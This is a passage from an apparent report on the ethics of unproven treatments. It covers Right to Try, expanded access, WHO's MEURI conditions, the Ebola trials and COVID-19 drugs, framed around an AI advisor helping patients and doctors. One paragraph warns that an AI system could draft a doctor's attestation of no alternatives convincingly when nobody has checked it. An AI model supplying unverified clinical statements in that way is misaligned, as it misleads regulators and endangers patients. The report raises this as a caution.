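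In 2006, a federal appeals court panel accepted the claim of a right by two votes to one. The full court reversed that decision in 2007, by eight votes to two. Under the Supreme Court's test, the Constitution protects a right it doesn't mention only if that right is deeply rooted in the nation's history. The alliance had pointed out that Congress did not require proof of effectiveness until 1962. The majority answered that governments had regulated the safety of drugs for much longer, and that passing phase 1 does not establish safety because later trials test it too. It rejected the comparison with self-defence because a person who takes an unproven and possibly unsafe drug is not using reasonable force against a threat. Without a fundamental right at stake, the FDA needed only a rational basis for its rules, and protecting patients from dangerous drugs was enough. The dissenting judges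 thought the majority had described the right too narrowly. They argued that a court will find no tradition of protecting "access to experimental drugs", but may well find one of protecting efforts to save one's life. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2008.

Even a correct ruling on the Constitution can leave the moral question open. The law professor Eugene Volokh argued in 2007 that the comparison with self-defence is sound, and that the patient may have the better claim, since a person fighting off an attacker may kill someone while the patient endangers only herself. One objection is that force usually stops attackers, while nobody knows whether the drug does anything to her cancer. Volokh's side can answer that people may defend themselves by desperate means when they have no better ones. That seems right, but it is a stronger reason to let her take the risk than to tell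 her the risk is worth taking.

In *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017), the philosopher Jessica Flanigan starts from informed consent. Doctors must accept a patient's refusal of treatment even when refusing will kill her, because it is her body and she knows best what she values. Flanigan argues that the same reasons support her right to take a dangerous drug. Critics reply that a general right to buy drugs after phase 1 would affect other patients' treatment, while one patient's refusal hardly does. A company that could sell a drug for years without showing that it works would have less reason to run a large trial, and patients would have less reason to join one. Something similar happened with bone marrow transplants for breast cancer. Defenders of access can reply that dying people have no duty to spend their last months helping research.

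The objection about trials is strong against a general right to buy any drug after phase 1, but weak against this woman's request, because the trial has already turned her away. The FDA's condition that access must not interfere with trials separates these cases fairly well. The alliance claimed a right only against the government, so even if it had won, the company could still have refused her. It would take a further argument to show that a company owes its drug to anyone who asks. An advisor can accurately tell her that she is free to ask for the drug and that the FDA will probably allow it, but that she has no legal right to receive it.

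### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The FDA revised its questions-and-answers guidance on expanded access in October 2025, but the bigger changes concern treatments for very few people. In 2025 a baby known as KJ, who had a rare genetic disease, became the first person to receive a gene-editing treatment designed for one patient. He was ill enough to be listed for a liver transplant, and the FDA cleared the plan after a week's review, according to OTS's *FDAs Plausible Mechanism Pathway for Personalized Therapies* (2026). That November the agency's leaders proposed a "plausible mechanism" route for approving similar treatments, and in February 2026 they issued draft guidance, FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026).

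The draft guidance, which is non-binding, covers diseases so rare that a randomised trial may be impossible. A developer must identify the specific abnormality that causes the disease and aim the treatment at it or at its immediate biological effects. The developer must also know how the disease progresses without treatment, confirm that the treatment hit its target, and show that patients did better than expected without it. BioSpace's *FDA’s Bespoke Pathway To Focus on Gene Editing and RNA-Based Treatments* quotes the FDA as saying that one well-controlled investigation with confirmatory evidence can support approval. McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* stresses that the legal standards for approval stay the same.

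Expanded access lets a patient take a drug before anyone has shown that it works, while the plausible mechanism framework changes how a developer can show that a drug works. The framework wouldn't help the woman with pancreatic cancer, because her disease is common enough for randomised trials. An advisor also shouldn't take the name to mean that a plausible mechanism is enough. The framework requires much more than that, and nearly every drug that fails in trials had a plausible mechanism at the start.

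On 27 October 2026 the FDA issued another draft guidance, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026). It would let developers study several variants of a gene-editing product under one investigational new drug application (IND), according to RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance on individualized gene editing products*. In *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies*, Jensen (2026) describes the aim as a framework for approving treatments that benefit different subsets of patients with the same disease. The acting FDA commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, writes in *Delivering Answers and Hope for Rare Disease Families* (2026) that nearly 95% of patients with rare diseases have no approved treatment.

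Politicians have tried to widen Right to Try. An executive order of April 2026 directs the FDA and the Drug Enforcement Administration to set up access to psychedelic drugs, including ibogaine, under the Act (Foley & Lardner, *Psychedelics and the Executive Order*). Ibogaine has serious safety risks (PBS News, *Trump signs order to speed review of psychedelics*, 2026). An executive order can't change the Act's conditions, so a patient would still need to have a life-threatening disease, and it isn't clear how many people with depression or trauma would qualify. In June, Representative Andy Biggs and Senator Ron Johnson introduced a bill to create a route for individualised treatments, which would also cover severely debilitating diseases (Rossmann, *Biggs Introduces Right to Try Bill*, 2026).

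Montana has gone furthest, with laws in 2023 and 2025 that opened experimental drugs to people who aren't terminally ill and allowed the state to license clinics that provide them. MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana’s new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026) reports that a review board had approved the first drug by September 2026. One of the entrepreneurs involved works on anti-ageing treatments. A healthy 50-year-old who takes an unproven anti-ageing drug may be risking thirty good years, so the arguments made for people like Abigail Burroughs don't apply to him. An AI advisor can infer very little from Montana's permission about whether someone should take a treatment. It should also mention that state permission does not exempt a clinic from federal drug law.

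### What each gatekeeper knows

The woman and the four parties who must agree to her expanded access each know something the others don't. The woman knows what she wants to do with four months. Her oncologist has examined her and knows how well her liver works. The company knows how many doses exist, and may know of side effects it hasn't published yet. The FDA sees confidential data from many companies, so it may have just learned that a similar drug caused liver failure. Johnson & Johnson gives this as its reason for wanting the FDA's review, citing "safety data of which the FDA may be uniquely aware". The ethics board knows less about the drug than the oncologist, the company or the FDA, but it isn't selling the drug or desperate to save a particular patient, so it may notice that a consent form promises too much.

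An AI advisor can do much of the research and paperwork involved. It can search for other trials that would take her, which matters because a trial would monitor her more closely and its results would help others. It can find the company's policy on expanded access, which US law generally requires companies to publish, and learn within minutes whether the company considers such requests. It can organize her medical history and draft the application for the oncologist to correct. For the doctor on the ward, it can list what the FDA official will ask on the phone and keep track of the five-day and fifteen-day deadlines. A doctor who has never done this might otherwise give up because of the paperwork.

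The advisor can't examine the patient's liver, see the company's unpublished results or grant the FDA's permission. Its opinion of the drug rests on public information and what she has told it, and it should say so. For the same reason, it should normally point her to expanded access before Right to Try. Skipping FDA review through Right to Try would save her a few days at most, and she would lose the one reviewer who may know about a danger that she, her oncologist and the advisor have no way to look up.

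The FDA relies on the oncologist's statement that no satisfactory alternative exists, and an AI system can write that statement convincingly even if nobody has checked it. The advisor should leave such statements blank until the oncologist supplies the facts. The checks are also weaker if everyone relies on the same source. If the oncologist, the company's medical officer and the chair of the ethics board all read the same AI summary of the phase 1 trial, and it leaves out the two cases of liver damage, all three could miss the problem and let the application through.

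## Unproven treatments in Ebola outbreaks

The largest Ebola epidemic on record began in Guinea in December 2013 and soon spread to neighbouring countries. Doctors had no proven treatment. They gave fluids and other supportive care, and more than half of their patients died, according to *Challenges in preparing and implementing a clinical trial at field level*.

In early August 2014, two American medical missionaries with Ebola received ZMapp, a mixture of three antibodies for which no human data existed. A Spanish missionary and two Liberian doctors received it soon afterwards. In *Emergency use of unproven clinical interventions outside clinical trials*, written for the World Health Organization (WHO), Mastroleo, Upshur and colleagues (2022) quote a member of the ethics group that WHO then set up, who wrote that "ethics seemed to have vanished." By this account, it is still unclear how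 the charity Samaritan's Purse got the drug, no criteria or protocol determined who received the few doses, and nobody mentioned collecting standard data to judge their effect.

A panel that WHO convened on 11 August agreed that doctors could ethically offer treatments that had shown promise in the laboratory and in animals, even if they had not been tested in human trials. It asked for informed consent, free choice, confidentiality, openness about care and community involvement. It also said that anyone who used such a treatment had a "moral obligation to collect and share all data generated", even when treating a single patient on compassionate grounds.

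Critics complained that WHO had assembled the panel hastily and that it was unrepresentative, but few disputed its conclusion. A larger panel, with ethicists and social scientists from West Africa, met in October and coined the term "monitored emergency use of unregistered and experimental interventions", or MEURI. The panel avoided "compassionate use" because some countries let doctors use drugs under that name without monitoring patients or contributing evidence.

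### The conditions of MEURI

Under the 2022 text, health workers may use an unproven treatment outside a trial only if they and the authorities meet twelve conditions:

1. A competent authority has declared a public health emergency, and the treatment is for the disease involved.
2. No proven treatment exists, or the existing ones are unsatisfactory.
3. Nobody can start research on the treatment immediately.
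4. A qualified scientific committee finds at least laboratory or animal evidence for the treatment's safety and effectiveness, and judges that the likely benefits outweigh the risks.
5. Using the treatment does not delay necessary research or take staff and money from effective care.
6. The national regulator, or another relevant authority, approves the use after review by a qualified ethics committee.
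7. The authorities minimise the risks, with a plan that covers whom to exclude and when to stop.
8. Those in charge plan how patients will move into research or ordinary care when the emergency use ends.
9. The authorities set fair rules for sharing scarce doses.
10. The patient, or someone authorised to decide for the patient, gives informed consent.
11. The authorities work with the community, and nobody overstates the evidence.
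12. Those responsible monitor the patients for safety and signs of benefit, and promptly share the results.

The fourth condition requires only modest evidence. Mastroleo and colleagues give ZMapp in 2014 as an example of a treatment that could qualify on laboratory or animal results alone, so the clinician's antibody might qualify too. The third condition is much stricter, because doctors may not use MEURI to avoid a feasible trial or just to get a drug to patients faster. The text does recognise some other reasons for treating people outside a trial, such as living too far from a research centre, failing to meet the trial's entry criteria or refusing to enrol, though it calls refusal a particularly controversial reason.

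Health workers may never waive consent. A doctor who privately thinks the drug works must still tell the patient that scientists don't know whether it does. The text sets no limit on how many patients can receive an unproven drug, but notes that some authorities may set one, such as 3, 10 or 100, to push doctors towards a proper trial. According to the text, the duty to care for patients doesn't oblige a doctor to give an unproven drug, even if the patient or family demands it.

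### Is MEURI research under another name?

G. Owen Schaefer, a bioethicist in Singapore, argues in *Research by any other name* (2023) that MEURI is effectively research, for four reasons. First, it is partly meant to produce evidence that adds to general knowledge. Second, doctors must decide in advance what data to collect and share, as in a prospective observational study. Third, they must write a detailed protocol and submit it to a committee, by default a research ethics committee. Fourth, people who used MEURI during the COVID-19 pandemic often treated it as research. A Tunisian protocol had a study number and listed primary and secondary outcomes, and an Argentine team called its patients "participants" and "subjects".

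If Schaefer is right, a hospital that can meet MEURI's conditions could do research and should follow the existing research rules. MEURI wouldn't help hospitals that can't do research, because they probably couldn't write the protocol or find the committee either. Schaefer's *If it walks like a duck* (2024) calls for a simpler system for these hospitals and suggests that clinical ethics committees, which advise on patient care, could provide the oversight.

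Mastroleo and colleagues had already given the main reply. Like the *Belmont Report*, they distinguish treatment from research by its primary aim, and the primary aim of MEURI is to benefit the people treated. They accept that MEURI resembles research and use research committees for that reason. On this view, a doctor who keeps careful records to help later patients is still treating the current one.

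The reply works as a matter of definition, but it doesn't solve the practical problem. Epidemic Ethics (2022), in a seminar report, also describes the framework as little known and inherently complex. The use of MEURI in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 shows that monitored use can fall far short of research. Doctors there offered four experimental drugs under MEURI after an Ebola outbreak began in August, and by 1 January 2019, 248 patients had received one of them. WHO's regional office reported that some patients had seemed to improve but that there had been "no scientific evaluation" of whether the drugs were safe or worked. Calling this use research would have done little for the patients. They needed a comparison of the drugs, which a randomised trial provided from November.

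### Randomising patients with a deadly disease

People disagreed strongly in 2014 about whether a trial should assign some Ebola patients to supportive care alone. *Reconfiguring Social Value in Health Research Through the Lens of Liminality* describes the concern that affected communities might not accept trials that randomised individuals to a drug or a placebo. A community facing such a disease may care more about a chance of treatment now than about knowledge later. Families who hear that half the patients in a treatment centre don't get the drug may also keep sick relatives at home, where the disease can spread.

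International guidelines from 2016 take the opposite view, that research should be "an integral part of disaster response" and that doctors should avoid widespread emergency use of treatments without adequate data. *Social value, clinical equipoise, and research in a public health emergency* (London, 2018) discusses this position. Supporters of the guidelines can appeal to clinical equipoise, because a patient assigned to usual care is not denied anything known to be better. The drug could also be harmful, and when half of patients survive on supportive care, a toxic drug could kill as many people as an effective drug could save.

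Much of the disagreement is about whether doctors could recognise a good drug without a control group. They could if the disease killed everyone, because even a few survivors would be strong evidence. But Ebola doesn't kill everyone, and its death rate varies a lot. In one trial in West Africa, 37% of patients on standard care died, while the death rate across the later Congolese outbreak was about 67%. If 50% of patients on a new drug died, the drug would look harmful compared with the first figure and effective compared with the second.

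The case for randomising is therefore stronger than the case against it, but the worry about trust is legitimate. When researchers have several promising drugs, they can reduce that worry by giving every patient one of them, chosen at random.

### JIKI and favipiravir

In *Experimental Treatment with Favipiravir for Ebola Virus Disease (the JIKI Trial)*, Sissoko, Laouenan and colleagues (2016) report on a trial that Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the French research institute INSERM and the Guinean authorities chose to run without a control group. The investigators gave every participant high doses of favipiravir, a Japanese influenza drug, and compared their death rate with that of earlier patients. WHO's experts had made the drug a priority because it had good human safety data and had worked against Ebola in the laboratory and in animals.

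*Ebola virus disease and critical illness* reports that the trial included 111 patients and that their survival was similar to that of earlier patients. *The number of cases, mortality and treatments of viral hemorrhagic fevers* describes a single-arm favipiravir trial, apparently the same one, in which 54% of patients given the drug died, compared with 55% of the comparison group.

These figures leave open whether favipiravir helped or harmed patients. With 111 patients and a 54% death rate, the margin of error from chance alone runs from about 45% to 63%. The drug might have saved one patient in ten, or it might have killed a few. These estimates also depend on the earlier patients having been equally sick and received equally good care. *Discovering Drugs for the Treatment of Ebola Virus* notes that many people found the results hard to interpret for this reason.

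The JIKI trial provided useful evidence that favipiravir was unlikely to be a near-cure. But uncontrolled comparisons of the drug gave conflicting results. In one retrospective study, 44% of patients on favipiravir died, compared with 65% of those on standard care alone. A doctor who saw only that study might have concluded that the drug saved about one patient in five.

### PREVAIL II and ZMapp

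Researchers in Liberia, Sierra Leone, Guinea and the United States tested ZMapp in a randomised trial called PREVAIL II, in which the control group received standard care alone. The epidemic was ending, and they stopped after enrolling only 72 patients. According to *Anti-Ebola therapy for patients with Ebola virus disease*, 8 of 36 patients in the ZMapp group died (22%), compared with 13 of 35 in the control group (37%).

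From these results, the investigators calculated a 91.2% probability that ZMapp was better than usual care. They had decided in advance to declare it superior only if the probability passed 97.5%. In a more conventional analysis, the results were consistent with anything from 36 fewer deaths per hundred patients to 7 more.

After this trial, a doctor with a dying patient, a dose of ZMapp and no better treatment had good reason to use the drug, because a 91% chance of some benefit is much higher than for most unproven drugs. But the trial left it very uncertain how much ZMapp helped, and it gave no reason to stop comparing ZMapp with other drugs. Its 72 patients were 0.25% of everyone who caught Ebola in the epidemic. If one patient in fifty had joined, the trial would have had almost 600.

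People soon treated ZMapp's effectiveness as nearly settled, although the drug had not passed the test its own investigators had set. A 2018 review, *Safeguarding against Ebola*, said that ZMapp was "widely considered to be a component of standard of care".

### PALM

The four drugs in use under MEURI in Congo in 2018 were ZMapp, the antiviral remdesivir, and two newer antibody treatments, mAb114 and REGN-EB3. Congolese and American research institutes led a trial of all four, with WHO, MSF and other partners. The trial, named PALM from the Swahili for "together save lives", started about four months into the outbreak. Mulangu, Dodd and colleagues report the results in *A randomized, controlled trial of Ebola Virus Disease therapeutics*.

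The investigators randomly assigned patients in equal numbers to the four drugs and counted how many had died after 28 days. *The Evolution of Medical Countermeasures for Ebola Virus Disease* explains that they used ZMapp as the control because of PREVAIL II. Every patient got a drug that might help, so nobody risked getting supportive care alone.

They planned to enrol 725 patients. In August 2019, an independent safety board reviewed the data on 499 of them, according to Laboratory Equipment's *New Ebola Drugs Outperform ZMapp, Reduce Mortality Rates in Congo*. REGN-EB3 had crossed the threshold for success, and mAb114 also looked better than ZMapp. The board recommended giving only those two drugs from then on. By that time 681 patients had enrolled. *Insights on Current FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies Against Ebola Virus Infection* gives these death rates:

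| Drug | All patients | Patients with a high viral load |
|---|---|---|
| ZMapp | 50% | 85% |
| Remdesivir | 53% | 85% |
| mAb114 | 35% | 70% |
| REGN-EB3 | 34% | 64% |

Suppose a Congolese doctor had asked an AI advisor in October 2018 which of the four drugs to give. The advisor would probably have chosen ZMapp, because it was the only one with encouraging results from a randomised trial in Ebola patients and reviews called it standard care. That choice would have been reasonable given the evidence, but it would have been wrong. For every hundred patients treated, about 15 more died on ZMapp than on either of the two better antibodies. The advisor could have given a better answer by adding that nobody had compared the four drugs and that a trial was about to start.

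PALM had no group on supportive care alone, so it couldn't measure the effect of ZMapp or remdesivir on deaths, although *Filovirus Neutralising Antibodies* states that the trial found no significant effect of either. *Effects of therapies for Ebola virus disease*, which combines PALM with PREVAIL II, finds it very uncertain whether ZMapp is better than standard care but concludes that the two newer antibodies are. The conclusion about the newer antibodies relies partly on an indirect comparison, through the few patients in PREVAIL II.

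Even with the best drugs, about a third of patients died, including most of those with a high viral load. The estimated risk of death also rose by 11% for each day treatment was delayed. Arrival times were not randomized, so other differences between early and late arrivals may explain some of that rise. It is still a good reason to start treatment quickly and to design trials that can enrol patients within hours.

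### The 2026 Bundibugyo outbreak

Congo is now having another large outbreak, caused by the Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the virus that PALM's patients had. By 2 December 2026, there had been 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). On 26 August, WHO had counted 5,794 cases and 2,786 deaths, so an average of about 35 people died each day between those dates. Violence is increasing in the affected areas, and health workers are still following up too few of the people who may have been infected.

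No treatment has been proven against Bundibugyo virus. An advisor could easily miss this, because a search for "Ebola treatment" turns up two approved antibodies with good trial results. Those results are for a different virus. For the same reason, remdesivir's poor result in the PALM trial doesn't show that it will fail against Bundibugyo.

A randomised trial called PARTNERS began enrolling patients in Congo on 2 July, according to WHO's *Patient enrolment begins in a scientific trial* (2026). It is testing remdesivir and an antibody treatment called MBP134. Khusainov (2026), writing for the Russian site Medical Insider, adds that the researchers will also test whether the combination works better than either treatment alone. There had been just over 1,400 cases in the country when the trial opened. The investigators had published no results by early December, the month they were expected.

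Doctors who use either drug outside the trial will find it hard to judge their own results because the outbreak's death rate is uncertain. Dividing the 6,209 deaths by all confirmed cases gives a rate of 49.5%, but WHO lists only 3,512 recoveries, so more than 2,800 patients may still be ill or have unreported outcomes. Among patients with a known outcome, 64% died. That figure may be too high, since officials may hear of deaths sooner than recoveries. If half of a ward's patients died on MBP134, its doctors could conclude that the drug did nothing or that it saved one patient in seven, depending on which figure they used.

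### Fairness between rich and poor countries

The Charité hospital in Berlin has also treated a Bundibugyo patient with experimental therapy, and a team there reported on the case in August, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Charité-Team berichtet über experimentelle Behandlung von Bundibugyo-Ebola-Patient* (2026). Some people will compare this case to that of the missionaries in 2014, because a patient in a rich country is getting individual attention while thousands of Congolese wait.

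Whether the treatment was unfair depends partly on whether it used a dose that a patient in Congo would otherwise have received. If it did, the Berlin patient's location alone did not justify giving them the dose. Under MEURI's ninth condition, authorities should allocate scarce doses by medical need and suitability, and must ignore wealth, celebrity and pressure from social media. If the drug was plentiful, withholding it from the Berlin patient would have helped nobody in Congo. An advisor asked to find an experimental drug for a patient in a rich country should therefore check whether the supply is limited and whether a trial needs it.

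Even with enough doses, access would be unequal. A university hospital in a rich country can quickly find specialists, an ethics committee and a regulator. Mastroleo and colleagues acknowledge that many poorer countries lack a well-functioning research ethics system even for ordinary studies. If every country must meet the same twelve conditions, patients in countries without the institutions to do so will wait longer or receive drugs with no oversight. WHO can reduce this gap by preparing protocols before an outbreak and lending experts to review them, which would be much better than dropping the conditions for poor countries.

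Patients in poor countries may also have a second grievance, that they bear the risks of research while others get most of the benefit. A trial in Congo gives Congolese patients early access to promising drugs, but it would be unfair if the successful drug then went mainly into the stockpiles of rich countries. Before a trial starts, sponsors should agree on how they will supply the drug to the places that host it. After the West African epidemic, ZMapp's maker worked with US agencies to keep the drug available in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone as well as the United States, although it later turned out to be inferior.

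### The clinician's request when a trial is open

Suppose the authorities have declared an emergency and a randomised trial of the antibody is already enrolling patients on the clinician's ward, where the 30-year-old man is getting worse.

The advisor should tell the doctor to offer the man a place in the trial tonight and not to give him the antibody outside it. MEURI's third condition is not met because research is already under way, and wanting to guarantee him the drug does not justify an exception. The advisor can help by checking the entry criteria against his chart, finding the on-call investigator's number, and preparing a plain explanation for him or his family. If the trial is well run, he might enter it within an hour or two.

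The doctor may understandably dread seeing the patient assigned to usual care, but can't know from one monkey study which group will do better. Doctors had much better evidence for ZMapp in 2018, and it still did considerably worse than two other drugs.

If he doesn't meet the trial's entry criteria, perhaps because his kidneys are failing, he might still receive the antibody under MEURI, but only if the authorities have approved a separate protocol for excluded patients and there are enough doses for the trial as well. The doctor should also ask whether the antibody is riskier for someone with failing kidneys, since that may be why the trial excludes him.

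If a patient is eligible for the trial but refuses to join, the doctor must respect that decision and give him the best usual care. The advisor should not suggest refusing the trial as a way to get the drug, because that would draw patients away from it.

### The clinician's request when no trial is within reach

Now suppose the nearest trial is two days away by road and the man would not survive the journey. The third condition no longer rules out giving him a dose, but the other eleven still apply.

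The advisor should first find out whether the country already has an approved MEURI protocol that covers the antibody, as Congo did for four drugs early in the 2018 outbreak. If it does, the doctor can follow that protocol, which should cover who may receive a dose, how to choose among the nineteen patients, what to monitor and where to send the results. The man's condition is not a reason to pass him over. In PALM, patients with a high viral load died more often on every drug, but their death rate was 64% on REGN-EB3, compared with 85% on ZMapp.

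Without a protocol, MEURI does not permit the dose tonight. No scientific committee has assessed the antibody, no ethics committee has reviewed its use, and neither is likely to meet before morning. Mastroleo and colleagues conclude that a use that fails the criteria is probably irresponsible and should not go ahead. This is the kind of case Schaefer had in mind, where research is impossible and MEURI's requirements are nearly as demanding as those for research.

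The Declaration of Helsinki is more permissive than MEURI because it doesn't require a committee's approval first. It seems the better guide for giving one dose to one dying man, if national law allows it. WHO wrote MEURI largely to prevent the uncontrolled spread of unproven drugs, and a single recorded dose does little to spread them. This argument gets weaker with each further dose, because a series of single doses can become an uncontrolled programme.

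The advisor should therefore tell the doctor plainly that the dose would fall outside MEURI, and help the doctor reach the national regulator and an outside specialist by phone. If the regulator forbids the dose, the doctor should not give it. If the law allows it and the specialist sees no particular danger, the advisor can say that giving the dose is defensible but not obligatory. The man or his family must be told that no human has ever taken the antibody, that about half of patients survive without it, and that it could make him worse.

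The doctor should keep the other three doses until the authorities have considered a protocol, which the advisor can start drafting while the doctor is with the patient. The advisor can also prepare a sheet for recording the time of the dose, the patient's viral load if the ward can measure it, any reactions, and whether he survives. The doctor should send that record to the health authorities even if the patient dies, since doctors elsewhere may be about to give the same antibody.

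## Unproven treatments in the COVID-19 pandemic

In the spring of 2020, nearly every government had to answer a request like the ministry's. Doctors had no proven treatment for COVID-19, but they had many existing drugs, some of which stopped the virus in cell cultures. Researchers later tested several of these drugs in large trials, so we can check how advice given in the first month would have turned out.

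### Emergency use authorizations

An emergency use authorization lets the FDA allow an unapproved product, or a new use of an approved one, during a declared emergency. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) sets out the procedure. The US health secretary must first declare that circumstances justify such authorizations. A company or government agency can then ask for one, and the FDA may grant it if four conditions hold:

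1. The disease is serious or life-threatening.
2. It is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective".
3. The known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks.
4. There is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

To approve a drug, the FDA needs "substantial evidence" that it works, which normally means well-controlled trials. Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) contrast this with the lower standard for emergency authorization. For that, the FDA considers all available evidence, including laboratory and animal results, and requires data from controlled trials only if such data exist. An emergency authorization also covers a whole group of patients, so doctors don't have to apply for each patient as they do under expanded access.

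"May be effective" can describe very different amounts of evidence. The FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine on the basis of cell cultures and a few small reports. Citeline's *COVID-19 Vaccines* reports that FDA officials expected evidence for COVID-19 vaccines comparable to what full approval requires. An advisor that tells someone a treatment is "FDA-authorised" should therefore also say what evidence the agency had. The emergency power is still in use, and FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* lists an August 2025 declaration for the New World screwworm, a parasitic fly.

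### Hydroxychloroquine

Hydroxychloroquine is a cheap malaria drug that doctors also prescribe for lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. In March 2020, a team in Marseille reported that the virus disappeared faster in COVID-19 patients who took it. The study compared 20 patients on the drug with 16 who were not, but the team had not assigned them at random. The team also left six other treated patients out of the analysis, three of whom had gone to intensive care and one of whom had died. The journal retracted the paper in December 2024 (Fortune, 2024).

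The FDA authorized the drug on 28 March 2020 for certain hospital patients who could not join a trial. According to the memorandum that later revoked the authorization (FDA, 2020), the agency knew that day about the cell cultures, a brief report on 100 patients in China, the French study, and several countries' existing recommendations of the drug. By 22 May the national stockpile had sent out about 2.4 million courses of treatment. Doctors were supposed to report what happened to each patient, but the government had received reports on only 1,763. About 32% of those patients had died, but there was no comparison group.

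RECOVERY, a British trial, tested hydroxychloroquine and other drugs by randomly assigning hospital patients to one of them or to usual care. It stopped testing hydroxychloroquine on 5 June, eleven weeks after enrolling its first patient. *Current COVID-19 treatments*, a review, reports that in the final figures, 27.0% of 1,561 patients on the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25.0% of 3,155 on usual care. The two extra deaths per hundred could be due to chance, but a worthwhile benefit had become very unlikely. The FDA revoked the authorization on 15 June.

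By then the agency's pharmacologists had also rechecked the cell culture argument. They calculated that the authorised doses would leave far too little free drug in the lungs to stop the virus, and that a dose high enough to stop it would be too toxic. Somebody could have done this calculation in March, and an AI advisor could do it for the ministry's pill in a few minutes if the data on the drug were public.

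In March 2020, a cautious advisor would have told people to take hydroxychloroquine only in a trial. A permissive one would have recommended it because it was cheap and familiar, the disease was killing people, and there seemed to be little to lose. The drug turned out not to help hospital patients, and taking it exposed them to disturbances of heart rhythm. By early May the FDA had 109 reports of serious heart problems in COVID-19 patients on hydroxychloroquine or its close relative chloroquine, 25 of them fatal, although most of these patients were also taking an antibiotic with the same side effect. Shortages also endangered people with lupus, who needed the drug and had never asked for advice about COVID-19. Senator Warren's office (2020) wrote to the FDA about the shortages on 1 April.

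The ministry wants to treat everyone infected, most of whom will never be hospitalised. There is much less evidence on hydroxychloroquine for such people than for hospital patients. *The PRINCIPLE randomised controlled open label platform trial of hydroxychloroquine* enrolled higher-risk patients living at home. Of the 190 people on the drug, 7 were hospitalised or died, compared with 6 of the 194 on usual care. These are too few events to rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

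### Convalescent plasma

Convalescent plasma is the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from an infection. It contains antibodies, and doctors have been transfusing it into sick patients for over a century. By late March 2020 the evidence for using it against COVID-19 was a few reports on ten or fewer patients each. On 3 April the Mayo Clinic opened a national expanded access programme, and by late August about 94,000 American hospital patients had received plasma through it.

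The programme had no untreated comparison group. Its researchers compared patients who happened to get plasma rich in antibodies with those who got plasma containing fewer, and found about five fewer deaths per hundred patients in the first week among those who got the richer plasma. The FDA issued an emergency use authorization on 23 August. Its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, announced that plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 patients. He had mistaken a relative difference between two kinds of plasma for an absolute effect of treatment, and he apologised the next day.

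RECOVERY then randomly assigned 11,558 patients to plasma or usual care, and 24% died in each group. The American programme had treated about eight times as many people as were in the trial, but it had not shown whether plasma reduced deaths.

Plasma directly harmed few patients, because serious transfusion reactions were rare, and a permissive advisor could fairly say that its advice had killed hardly anyone. But plasma probably does work when given early. In a small Argentine trial, 16% of older patients who received antibody-rich plasma within three days of their first symptoms became severely ill, compared with 31% on placebo. In a later American trial of 1,181 outpatients, reported in December 2021, 2.9% of those given plasma went to hospital, compared with 6.3% of the others. The people who lost most were therefore patients in the first days of illness during 2020, who could have benefited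 from the plasma that doctors were giving to patients already too sick for it to help.

A strictly cautious advisor that only told everyone to wait would not have helped them either, because they needed someone to run the outpatient trial in April 2020.

### Ivermectin

Ivermectin is a cheap and generally safe drug against parasites. In April 2020 an Australian laboratory reported that it removed nearly all the virus from infected cells within two days. The laboratory used a concentration dozens of times higher than the approved dose produces in human blood. Peru's health ministry nevertheless added the drug to its treatment guidelines in May, with roughly the same evidence as the fictional ministry has for its pill.

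In November 2020 an Egyptian team posted a randomised trial in which ivermectin appeared to cut deaths by about 90%. Reviews that pooled it with other small trials also found a large benefit. The website that hosted the study withdrew it in July 2021, after a British student, Jack Lawrence, found copied text and apparently duplicated patient records. Some patients listed as dying in the study had apparently died before it began. Once reviewers removed this and other unreliable studies, the benefit largely disappeared. In the TOGETHER trial in Brazil, published in March 2022, 14.7% of 679 outpatients on ivermectin needed hospital care or long emergency observation, compared with 16.3% of 679 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain.

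Marginal Revolution's *Medical ethics?* (2021), a blog post written before the fraud came to light, makes a good case for the permissive side. It supports more trials and does not claim to know whether hospitals should use ivermectin. But it refuses to condemn those that did, because a lower standard of evidence might reflect a "higher standard" of concern for human lives, and people did not consider the drug harmful as doctors were giving it. The last point fairly describes the risk to one patient at a normal dose, but it overlooks the people who poisoned themselves with veterinary products and, later, those who relied on ivermectin instead of a vaccine.

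In the first month, a cautious advisor would have said that the concentration of ivermectin used in the laboratory could not be reached in the human body, which was true and easy to check. The question was harder by early 2021. An advisor that counted trials and averaged their results would have recommended ivermectin with some confidence. This would have been a mistake because at least one of the trials was probably invented. Before relying on a small trial with a spectacular result, an advisor should check whether the investigators have shared the individual patient data and whether anyone independent has examined it.

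### Dexamethasone and the costs of caution

Dexamethasone is a steroid that reduces inflammation. In March 2020 WHO advised doctors not to give steroids routinely to COVID-19 patients outside trials. Steroids weaken the immune response, and in earlier studies influenza patients who took them had died more often. Those studies were hard to interpret, because doctors tend to give steroids to the sickest patients.

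There was also evidence in favour of steroids. In February 2020 Spanish researchers published a randomised trial in 277 patients with severe lung failure from other causes, in which 21% of those on dexamethasone died within 60 days, compared with 36% of the rest. In March the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international group of intensive care specialists, weakly recommended steroids for COVID-19 patients on ventilators with this kind of lung failure. Informed experts disagreed, so a trial met Freedman's standard of clinical equipoise.

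RECOVERY randomly assigned 2,104 patients to a low dose of dexamethasone for up to ten days and 4,321 to usual care, according to *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19*. The investigators announced on 16 June that the drug saved lives. Overall 22.9% of patients on it died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% on usual care, but the effect depended heavily on how sick they were:

| Patients at the start | Deaths on dexamethasone | Deaths on usual care |
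|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| On oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| On neither | 17.8% | 14.0% |

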